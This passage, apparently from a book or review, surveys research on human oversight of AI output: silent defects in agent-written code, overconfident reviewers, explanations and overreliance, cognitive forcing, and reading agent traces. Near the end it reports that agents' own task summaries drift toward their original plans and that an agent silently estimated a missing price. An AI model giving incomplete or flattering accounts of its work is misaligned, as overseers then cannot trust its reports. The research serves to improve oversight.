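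Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, applied attention checks to AI-written code. Their tool, Clover, suggested code one line at a time to 55 students on a programming course, and occasionally suggested a line that was deliberately wrong for the task. For example, a student who needed to count up might see a line that counted down. Students who accepted the wrong line failed the check. Those who more often accepted suggestions with a single press of the tab key tended to fail more checks (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match).

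That correlation is partly built in, since a student who accepts everything fails every check by definition. Failing the checks was only weakly correlated with how well students did on the task (−0.17), which is more telling. Some students may have accepted a bad line and fixed it after running the program. A planted error can show that someone accepted a particular mistake at a particular moment, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the finished work.

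### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment that shows where checking fails. They asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python, a programming language, to complete six short tasks involving a gym's bookings and bills. Participants worked with a coding agent, an AI system that edits the program file itself. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code. In another two its code had a *visible defect*, which made the automatic tests fail and displayed a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two the code had a *silent defect*, and the tests passed. Participants could not submit a task until its tests passed, but they were told in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

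In the billing task, the program was supposed to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled amounts. The agent's version ignored refunds, a silent defect that would not necessarily show up if someone ran the supplied example again or tried a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A charge of $50 followed by a refund of $50 exposes it, because the total should be zero and the program gives $50.

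The researchers had usable results for 71 silent-defect tasks and traced how far each participant's checking got.

| Stage reached | All 71 tasks | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some check beyond the automatic tests | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| A check relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
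| Participant fixed the defect | 28 | 10 | 18 |

Participants fixed 26 of the 30 defects they had recognised in this way, and two more in other ways, such as reading the code and editing it directly. In total, they fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%).

Very few of the 43 failures came from not checking at all. In six, participants relied on the automatic tests alone. In 23, they added only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to "check" the code without saying what to look for. In five, they tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one. In another five, they misread evidence that was on the screen, and in the last four they saw the defect but failed to repair it. So in two-thirds of the failures, participants had tested nothing specific to the task. Once people had revealing evidence, they usually understood it.

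Participants were usually confident even when they failed. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round). Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a full point more thorough, on average, on the task where they succeeded. These ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's work on different tasks, because people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than others. A team leader will therefore learn very little from asking "are you sure?" but might learn something from asking "did you check this more carefully than you usually do?"

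Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairs, so the difference doesn't show that working slowly helps people catch errors. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they succeeded (62% against 43%), which fits their stopping to read and think. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

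Participants fixed 27.8% of silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. About 91% did extra checks in both rounds, and their confidence barely changed. The clearest change was that they recognised the defect in 19 tasks, up from 11. Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had actually performed. One participant, who had felt sure of all three and failed one, said this suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". The improvement may therefore come from feedback, practice or justified suspicion of the experimenters, and the study's design cannot separate these explanations.

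Participants who were more skilled in Python fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, each with two silent defects to find, so one more fix by a beginner would have raised that group's figure by about eight points. Participants who often handed multi-step tasks to AI were neither more thorough nor more successful than those who rarely did, which suggests that using agents does not by itself teach people to check them.

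A visible failure seemed to make people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This is consistent with complacency, with a single success enough to restore trust. However, the second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

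The 39% is a poor guide to how often people catch errors at work. It depends on which defects the researchers chose, since participants fixed 75% of the billing defects but only 8% of those in a task about overlapping classes. The tasks were short, and each program was a single function, whereas a real project may have thousands. Participants also had little to lose, and one said the tasks "felt low stakes". But errors were common in the study, where the agent's first attempt was wrong in four tasks out of six. If programmers, like people who search X-rays, miss more errors when errors are rare, a reviewer whose agent is wrong once in fifty tasks will do worse than these participants did.

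### Other studies of error detection

The 39% is a hit rate, which may reflect either how well people judge or how readily they suspect errors in general. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) measured how people judge both correct and incorrect AI output. They studied assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result and raise an error if it isn't. Developers hope that people can check a few AI-written assertions instead of reading a whole AI-written program. In an online survey, 86 Python programmers each judged ten assertions, half of them wrong. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones.

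In signal-detection terms, the programmers had a hit rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 26%. Their d′ was therefore only about 0.6, a third of that in the worked example. They also leaned towards acceptance, approving about 62% of the assertions when half were right, but their low sensitivity was a more serious problem than this bias. With a 2% error rate, about one in 27 flags from reviewers like these would be correct.

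One of the assertions shows how subtle an error can be. It checked a short function that took two lists and returned the elements they had in common, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect version of the assertion did not remove repeats from the first list, so for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it required [1, 1], although the function correctly returned [1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw the incorrect version rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

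Confidence again did not track accuracy, staying at about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was right or wrong and whether the programmer judged it correctly or incorrectly. Programmers took longer when they correctly rejected an assertion (123 seconds) than when they wrongly accepted one (97 seconds). Here they did not have to repair anything, so the difference supports the idea that finding an error takes extra work. Explanatory comments beside the assertions did not improve accuracy.

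Kaufman and Murali found no sign that programming experience, Python expertise or use of language models predicted accuracy. Their result matches that of *Looks Fine to Me* for AI use but not for Python expertise. Their survey had more than twice as many participants, so its result deserves some weight. The results may differ because participants in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment could run the agent's code on their own examples, where programming skill could help, while survey participants mostly had to judge assertions by reading them. Older models wrote those assertions, and although newer models make fewer mistakes, the remaining ones are not necessarily easier to see.

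Doctors do no better with text. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians corrected them before sending the replies. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors.

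The physicians missed omissions about as often as false statements. This is surprising, because *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that writes clinical notes, argues that omissions may be especially hard for people to catch, since they have to notice that something is absent. The physicians may have caught too few errors of either kind for a difference to show. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that AI systems used as reviewers were much worse at catching omissions than false statements, so an employer cannot assume that an automatic checker will catch the omissions people miss.

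Human review can still catch many errors. *For the record* also reports that clinicians cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% by reviewing notes made by speech recognition. Those errors were common, so reviewers had good reason to expect them, and a misheard word often makes a sentence read strangely. A modern language model's errors are rarer and usually appear in fluent prose.

### What the successful checkers did

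Kaufman and Murali asked ten more developers to think aloud as they judged five assertions each, and identified five strategies. Some developers compared the assertion with the function's description clause by clause, and some followed the logic from start to finish. Some tried an example that should pass, or looked for one that would fail. The rest of the time, the developers relied on whether the assertion seemed right.

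Developers used intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements and were wrong in seven of those, compared with four of the other 38. Intuition did not necessarily cause the errors, since developers may have resorted to it when an assertion was hard. Comparing clause by clause suited assertions that matched the description closely, because a missing requirement was then easy to spot. When developers decided that an assertion was wrong, they had usually found a counterexample, an input for which it failed. But in most of those cases they were already suspicious and used the counterexample to confirm it. Developers only occasionally looked for a counterexample to an assertion they thought was right. Doing so matters most for silent errors, which give no cause for suspicion.

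In *Looks Fine to Me*, the participants who caught silent defects mostly did so by running the code. They found a requirement nobody had tested, made up an input for which correct and incorrect code would give different results, and compared the result with the answer they knew to be correct. One noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case, although the program was supposed to treat them alike: "When I tested that requirement myself, it failed." Among those who relied on the agent to do this thinking, one asked it to "handle edge cases" and another had it write the tests. A test written by the agent can be good, but the person has to know what it covers and leaves out.

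None of the six silent defects needed an elaborate test.

| The program should | What the agent's code did wrong | An input that exposes it | Fixed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Merged classes that only touch | One class ends at 10:00 and the next starts at 10:00 | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped members after their first class | One member attends two classes | 3 of 12 |
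| Show each machine's latest status | Kept the first reading in the list | A newer reading listed after an older one | 4 of 12 |
| Order a waiting list by time of joining | Kept the first request in the list | A member's earlier request appears second | 5 of 11 |
| Merge tags whatever their capitals | Separated them again when sorting | "HIIT" and "hiit" | 6 of 12 |
| Subtract refunds from charges | Ignored refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

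Each of these inputs takes a few seconds to type, but thinking of them is harder. The person has to know what the program is for and ask where a plausible version would go wrong. Anyone who has run a gym, for example, knows that one class often starts the moment another ends.

The same method works without code. A claims handler who rereads the file behind a score of 0.83 is doing roughly what participants did when they reran the supplied example. If the handler suspects the repair was never done, asking the garage for the new bumper's delivery note is a better check, because the garage's answer would differ between an honest claim and an invented one.

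## Do explanations help people judge an AI's advice?

A claims handler who knew why the system produced the 0.83 would know better what to check. Many AI systems therefore show an explanation beside each recommendation. "Explanation" here means anything the system offers as a reason for the recommendation, whether or not it reflects the real cause. How much an explanation helps depends on its kind and on what the reader can do with it.

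### Five kinds of explanation

*Feature highlights* mark the inputs that most influenced an output, such as the size of the repair bill or a phrase in the customer's letter. If a model only adds up weighted inputs, highlights can show exactly what it did. For more complex models, tools such as LIME and SHAP estimate each input's influence afterwards. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) points out that these estimates only approximate the model's reasoning. The handler has to know enough about claims to tell whether the highlighted input should matter.

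*Similar cases* are past claims that resemble the current one, shown with their outcomes. They show why the model gave its advice only if the model works by comparing cases. Otherwise they are extra evidence, and the handler has to judge which similarities matter. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments by Chen and colleagues, one with tables of data and one with text, in which similar cases improved people's overall performance and feature highlights did not. But the survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that examples often persuade people to accept wrong predictions as well.

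*Counterfactuals* describe a change to the input that would have altered the output. For example, the score would have fallen below 0.5 if the repair bill had been a third lower. If the software has run the altered claim through the model, this is a true statement about the model's behaviour, though other changes would usually have altered the output too. The reader should not take it as a statement about the world, because lowering the bill would not change whether the claim was honest.

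A *confidence score* is the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right, given without a reason. It is useful if it is well calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten outputs marked "90% confident" are correct. The handler needs to know whether anyone has tested the score's calibration on similar claims, and below what score to start checking. Even a well-calibrated score doesn't show which high-confidence outputs are wrong.

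*Written reasons* from a language model are the easiest explanations to read, but the research on self-explanation showed that they may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The handler has to separate the statements that can be checked against the file from those that merely sound right. Reading an AI agent's trace requires the same work over many more steps.

### Explanations that persuade

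Researchers hoped that explanations would lead people to accept an AI's advice when the reasons were good and reject it when they were bad. In many early experiments, people made better decisions with an AI that explained itself than they did alone, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI was much better at the task than the people were. Accepting more of its advice would have improved their decisions even if they had become no better at judging it. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87%.

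Bansal and colleagues ran experiments with 1,626 people, using an AI about as accurate as the participants. Participants decided whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a written argument for the logic questions.

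On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the highlights were right 88% of the time. In all three tasks, adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the recommendation and confidence alone, even when human experts wrote the explanations. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

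The book reviews were an exception. Explaining the AI's answer helped people somewhat when the AI was wrong about a review, possibly because most people could see its mistakes for themselves. An explanation may expose an error only to people who could nearly have found it without help.

Participants liked the explanations more than their results justified. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw explanations written by experts called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reports that in other research, too, people have preferred and trusted interfaces that made their decisions worse. Bansal and colleagues also coded a sample of participants' comments on how they had used the AI. About 42% of those who had seen explanations mentioned using them, but only about 5% said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning.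 Explanations have also led data scientists to trust faulty models. Other experts ignore explanations, and Simkute found in reviews of earlier research that doctors and other professionals often find them frustrating or too technical to be useful.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that these disappointing results came from the choice of tasks. They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Checking an AI's written argument about a passage takes roughly as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question, so the explanation saves no effort and people may as well accept the AI's answer.

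A simplified version of this trade-off says that checking is worth the effort when

c < p × L

where c is the cost of checking, p is the chance that the advice is wrong, and L is the loss from accepting wrong advice. Suppose that one score in ten is wrong and that accepting a wrong score costs the handler 30 minutes of extra work later. A check that always finds the error is then worth up to three minutes. If an explanation cuts the check from ten minutes to two, it becomes worth doing. If only one score in a hundred is wrong, the limit falls to 18 seconds and the handler has little reason to check even with the explanation. The loss here is the handler's own. The customer may lose far more, in which case a handler who acts sensibly from their own point of view will check too little.

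Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the mazes were easy, people accepted wrong answers just as often with an explanation as without one. When the mazes were hard, explanations reduced this overreliance. Overreliance also fell when the explanations were easier to follow and when correct answers earned more money. These results suggest that people who accept wrong advice are often responding to the time and rewards they are given, which an employer can change.

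Fok and Weld go further, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only so far as it lets the reader *verify* the answer. A highlighted path through a maze does this, because the reader can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Some mathematical problems are similar in that they are slow to solve but their solutions are quick to check. However, a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. Whether an explanation allows verification also depends on the exact question. A path to one exit proves very little about which of three exits is nearest, but the shortest paths to all three would settle it.

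The same kind of explanation can therefore help with one question but not another. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can quickly confirm the answer. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, the highlight doesn't confirm the answer, because the review may still be negative overall. If it is, the answer is what Fok and Weld call "plausible but wrong". An AI can also give a bad reason for a correct answer. A reader who notices the bad reason may reject the answer, and in any case has to solve the problem from scratch.

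On this view, an explanation's faithfulness matters little for a single decision. An invented justification can help readers if they can check it, while a complete list of a large model's weights is faithful but useless to them. Fok and Weld cite studies in which people decided no better with models simple enough to read directly than with after-the-fact approximations. Faithfulness matters more to someone who is testing or repairing the model, or learning where it fails over many cases. For example, the radiologist whose classifier relied on a letter at the edge of the X-ray needed to know what the classifier had used.

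Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of them, people given explanations of the AI's advice did better than either people or the AI alone, and the explanation seemed to be the reason. Those were also the only five in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification. However, they made these judgements after the results were known, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is partly a matter of opinion.

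*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a related test that researchers can apply in advance. It measures how much an explanation adds to what people already know about the answer. In a reanalysis of the review-judging experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the highlights added almost nothing, which is unsurprising because people could already read the review. In an experiment on detecting deceptive text, which people do poorly alone, all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. An insurer could first watch claims handlers work without explanations, then design explanations to address what they miss.

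For the fraud score, "unusual repair bill" is a poor explanation by either standard, because the handler has already seen the bill and the phrase does not show that anyone lied. "The same invoice number appears on a claim paid in March" is a good explanation, because the handler can check it in a few seconds by opening the March claim, and probably would not have found that claim otherwise. The match may still have an innocent cause, such as a garage that reuses its invoice numbers, so the handler needs to know how much it proves.

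Many decisions can't be checked when they are made, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Fok and Weld argue that this is a problem for the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. If two borrowers have identical applications and only one defaults, that definition makes it right to follow the AI in one case and wrong in the other. They prefer to ask whether the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better than the person would alone. This is a fairer standard for a team leader reviewing a handler's decisions, though the usual definition is easier to measure in an experiment.

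### What the averages show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a detectable difference to either comparison.

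The kind of task did matter. When people chose between fixed options, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better on average (0.19). This gain was based on only 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Checking an AI's recommendation is a decision task, so the loss is the relevant result for most supervisors.

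When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made results worse than leaving the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research group tested several tasks with the same AI accuracy and the same screen. In identifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If so, knowing the subject helps a supervisor more than an explanation on the screen does.

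The results varied a great deal between experiments. The finding about explanations is also less conclusive than it sounds, because it comes from comparing experiments that included them with others that did not, and these differed in many other ways. An average over every kind of explanation could also hide a few that work, as Fok and Weld would predict.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, covers only generative AI. AI agents found and coded the studies, producing 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people working with AI did better overall than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35). This time, experiments in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people alone. Explanations could have this effect by helping people judge the advice, or merely by persuading them to follow an AI that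 is better than they are. The analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons.

### Reasons and citations for doctors

Two recent experiments distinguish correct AI advice from incorrect advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI. Others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three forms: with little or no explanation, with step-by-step reasons, or as a ranked list of five possibilities with a short comment on each. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

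Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped radiologists find errors in the advice, but their figures give this little support. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%. The advantage of step-by-step advice remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but did not hold in a comparison limited to cases in which all three forms of advice were right or all were wrong. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step advice 30.4% of the time and the bare diagnosis 30.6% of the time, so the reasons apparently made wrong advice neither more persuasive nor easier to reject. With the ranked list, radiologists followed a wrong first suggestion far more often, in 63% to 80% of cases, though the three forms were not wrong about the same patients.

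Citations look like the kind of explanation that Fok and Weld recommend, because the reader can check them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested citations with 46 physicians, who each answered 16 questions about skin disease. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks, judged whether each passage supported the system's answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table shows what happened when the physician and the system could correct each other.

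| | Physician judged at least one passage supportive | Physician judged none supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, system wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Judging the citations was useful overall, since the system was right much more often when physicians found support for its answer. But when the system was wrong and physicians thought the citations supported its answer, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Such passages can discuss the right disease or drug without containing the fact that would settle the question. People who check citations need to ask whether the passage would read differently if the answer were false.

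The numbers for wrong advice are small, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the citations. Some physicians may have called a passage supportive because the system's answer had already convinced them. The researchers also told the physicians not to consult colleagues, textbooks or other sources, which they would often do next at work.

### Making people think first

If people skim explanations, designers can try to make them think before they see the advice, which researchers call *cognitive forcing*. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them. The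 analysis covered 199 people and found no significant differences between the three forcing methods, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but it did not improve their overall results. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, it also made people follow less of the good advice. Even with forcing, people who received wrong advice did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing makes most sense where accepting a wrong output does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

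In medicine, it may also matter less than it seems whether the doctor or the AI gives an opinion first. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software that runs counter to cognitive forcing, since suggestions helped when they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis and made little difference afterwards. Answering first protects doctors from a bad suggestion, but may also make them slow to give up a bad idea of their own.

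A *partial explanation* leaves some of the work to the reader. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen, Tag and colleagues (2025) asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 people to correct spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, though the results varied with the difficulty of the task and with how much people enjoy effortful thinking. A careful person can check the answers to both tasks on the spot, which is the favourable case in Fok and Weld's theory. Researchers have mostly tested cognitive forcing in single sessions, according to De Jong (2026) in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*. We therefore can't assume that a handler will still think during the 30-second wait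 after six months.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that with cognitive forcing, people think harder but still see explanations only for the machine's choice. The alternative, often called *evaluative AI*, gives no recommendation and presents evidence for and against each option the person is considering. The claims handler would see no score. If the handler suspected a staged accident, the software would list the evidence in the file for and against that idea, then do the same for an honest claim. The handler would need to think of plausible explanations and weigh the evidence, which is closer to investigating a claim than to approving a recommendation.

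The evidence for this approach is still indirect. When Bansal and colleagues highlighted words that supported each of two answers, people were less inclined to accept wrong advice than when they saw support for only one, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Spitzer and colleagues' ranked list shows a possible danger, that a list of options can look complete when the right one is missing. Unlike evaluative AI, however, that list put a favourite first. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, explored another design, in which the AI responds to the person's own reasons for a decision.

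### Rating the advice instead of explaining it

A screen can also flag doubtful advice without explaining it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (June 2026) tested this idea in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on a rubric for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

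According to the plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered for the trial, the traffic light showed the average confidence that three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, gave the recommendation. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%. One of the three models had also given the advice, so the cue came mostly, but not entirely, from other models.

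This is better evidence than most for a change to the screen, because the trial randomised working physicians and had blinded reviewers mark their answers. But the confidence interval is wide, so the true benefit could be anywhere from barely noticeable to large. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together. The figure might have made physicians warier of everything, or the traffic light might have shown them where to look, and each explanation would call for a different screen. Separate results for right and wrong recommendations would help to distinguish the two explanations, but the published summary does not give them.

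Half the recommendations were wrong, so a physician who grew suspicious of all of them would often have been right. If only one in fifty were wrong, the same suspicion would mostly waste time, and the light's usefulness would depend on how rarely it turned red for good advice. The researchers had also planted the errors. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes, which it may be less likely to detect, and a mistake that all three models shared would get a reassuring light.

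## How does the display of an AI's work change the skill needed to check it?

A claims handler judges one recommendation at a time. Other supervisors oversee work that lasts minutes or hours, such as a chemical process under automatic control, or an AI agent that searches websites, edits files and runs programs to complete a task. They have to find the step that went wrong before they can judge it, and the way the screen displays the work greatly affects how hard that is.

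### Noticing, understanding and anticipating

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is going on in a changing process. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, divided it into three levels in 1995. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as noticing what happened, understanding its significance and anticipating what may follow. For example, an operator notices that the level in a water tank has dropped, understands that a pump has failed, and anticipates that the tank will be empty in twenty minutes. Accurate gauges help the operator notice the drop, but the operator still has to work out what it means and what will happen next.

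*Ecological interface design*, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, moves some of that work onto the screen. The designer identifies constraints that a healthy process must obey, such as the conservation of mass, and draws them so that any departure is visible. For the tank, the constraint is

change in volume = inflow − outflow

If 10 litres of water a minute flow into a tank and 8 flow out, the volume should rise by 2 litres a minute. If the volume stays constant, water is escaping or a sensor is wrong. An operator with separate gauges has to remember this relation, read three numbers and subtract. An ecological display might join the inflow and outflow with a line whose slope shows how fast the tank should be filling, and put the actual level beside it. The operator can then see the mismatch even if nobody foresaw this fault or programmed an alarm for it.

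At the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel went out when the control system signalled the valve to close, whether or not the valve actually closed. The operators took the unlit light to mean that the valve had closed. They also saw a high water level in one vessel, concluded that the system held too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. A display that compared the water entering the system with the water accounted for might have exposed the leak, because it would not have relied on the light.

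Ecological design depends on known constraints, and office work has fewer of them than physical processes do. If an AI agent sorts 400 insurance claims into paid, refused and referred, the three totals must add up to 400, so a sum of 396 means that four claims are missing. But the totals would still add up if the agent refused the wrong claims.

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a scheme for making robots and software agents transparent to the people who supervise them. It follows Endsley's three levels. The table applies the scheme to an invented tool that advises an air traffic controller.

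| The supervisor needs to | The screen shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The agent's goal and current action | Turn flight A ten degrees left |
| Understand | Its reasoning | On its present course, flight A would pass within three miles of flight B |
| Anticipate | The outcome it projects, and how uncertain that is | After the turn the gap will be seven miles, or six if the wind changes |

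This gives the controller a fuller account, but all of it comes from the tool. If the tool has the wrong position for flight B, all three lines may be wrong and still agree with one another. To catch the error, the controller has to look at something the tool did not produce, such as the radar screen.

### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term *operational explainability* for what pilots and controllers need from such a display. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the *Concept Paper*, the term means clear and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with detail and timing that suit the situation. A 2026 EASA conference paper describes transparency and explainability more broadly, as the information people need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs.

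Much of the 2024 guidance concerns when to explain a system's actions. For example, if a system can lower an aircraft's landing gear by itself, the crew should know beforehand, because the change affects how the aircraft performs and they may want to refuse it. In an emergency, the explanation may have to wait until afterwards. Pilots also get part of the explanation before they fly, because their training helps them work out why the system did something. The guidance calls this "latent explainability". A sparse screen may therefore be enough for a well-trained crew but useless to anyone else.

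EASA also observes that users who trust a system may accept less detail, while those who don't may ask for more. This is probably true, but designing around it would be risky because people also tend to stop checking systems they trust. The guidance discusses detail and timing at length, but its objective that the manufacturer ensure explanations are valid is a single sentence.

EASA (2026) has since consulted on a new version that also covers "advanced automation", in which the user may be somewhere else, or not present at all, while the system operates. People who delegate tasks to AI agents are often in this position already and have to work out afterwards what happened.

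### What an agent's own report leaves out

When an AI agent finishes a task, it usually writes a summary of what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these summaries with the logs of 5,851 real programming sessions. The software around the agent, not the agent itself, records these logs. Sessions averaged about 60 actions, and a summary referred to about one action in eleven. That proportion was no different in sessions where the developer later had to correct the agent, so a developer can't take a sparse summary as a sign of trouble.

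A summary should leave things out. The method also matched each statement to at most one action, so "I ran the tests" counted once even if the agent had run them ten times. The one-in-eleven figure therefore understates how much the summaries report.

The further the agent departed from its original plan, the more its summary tended to resemble that plan, although in general the summaries did not resemble the plan more than the actual work. A summary may therefore be least informative when something unexpected has happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion about how often the summaries were false, because the AI model they used to judge this was too lenient. It accepted 66 of 99 sampled statements, while a person who read the same logs accepted 36.

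### Three studies of people reading traces

A supervisor who doesn't want to rely on the summary can read the trace, the record an agent shows of its steps, stated reasons and sources. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people find errors this way. Its three studies used Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. The agent's trace shows the plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who already knew about agents.

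In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They got a wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price.

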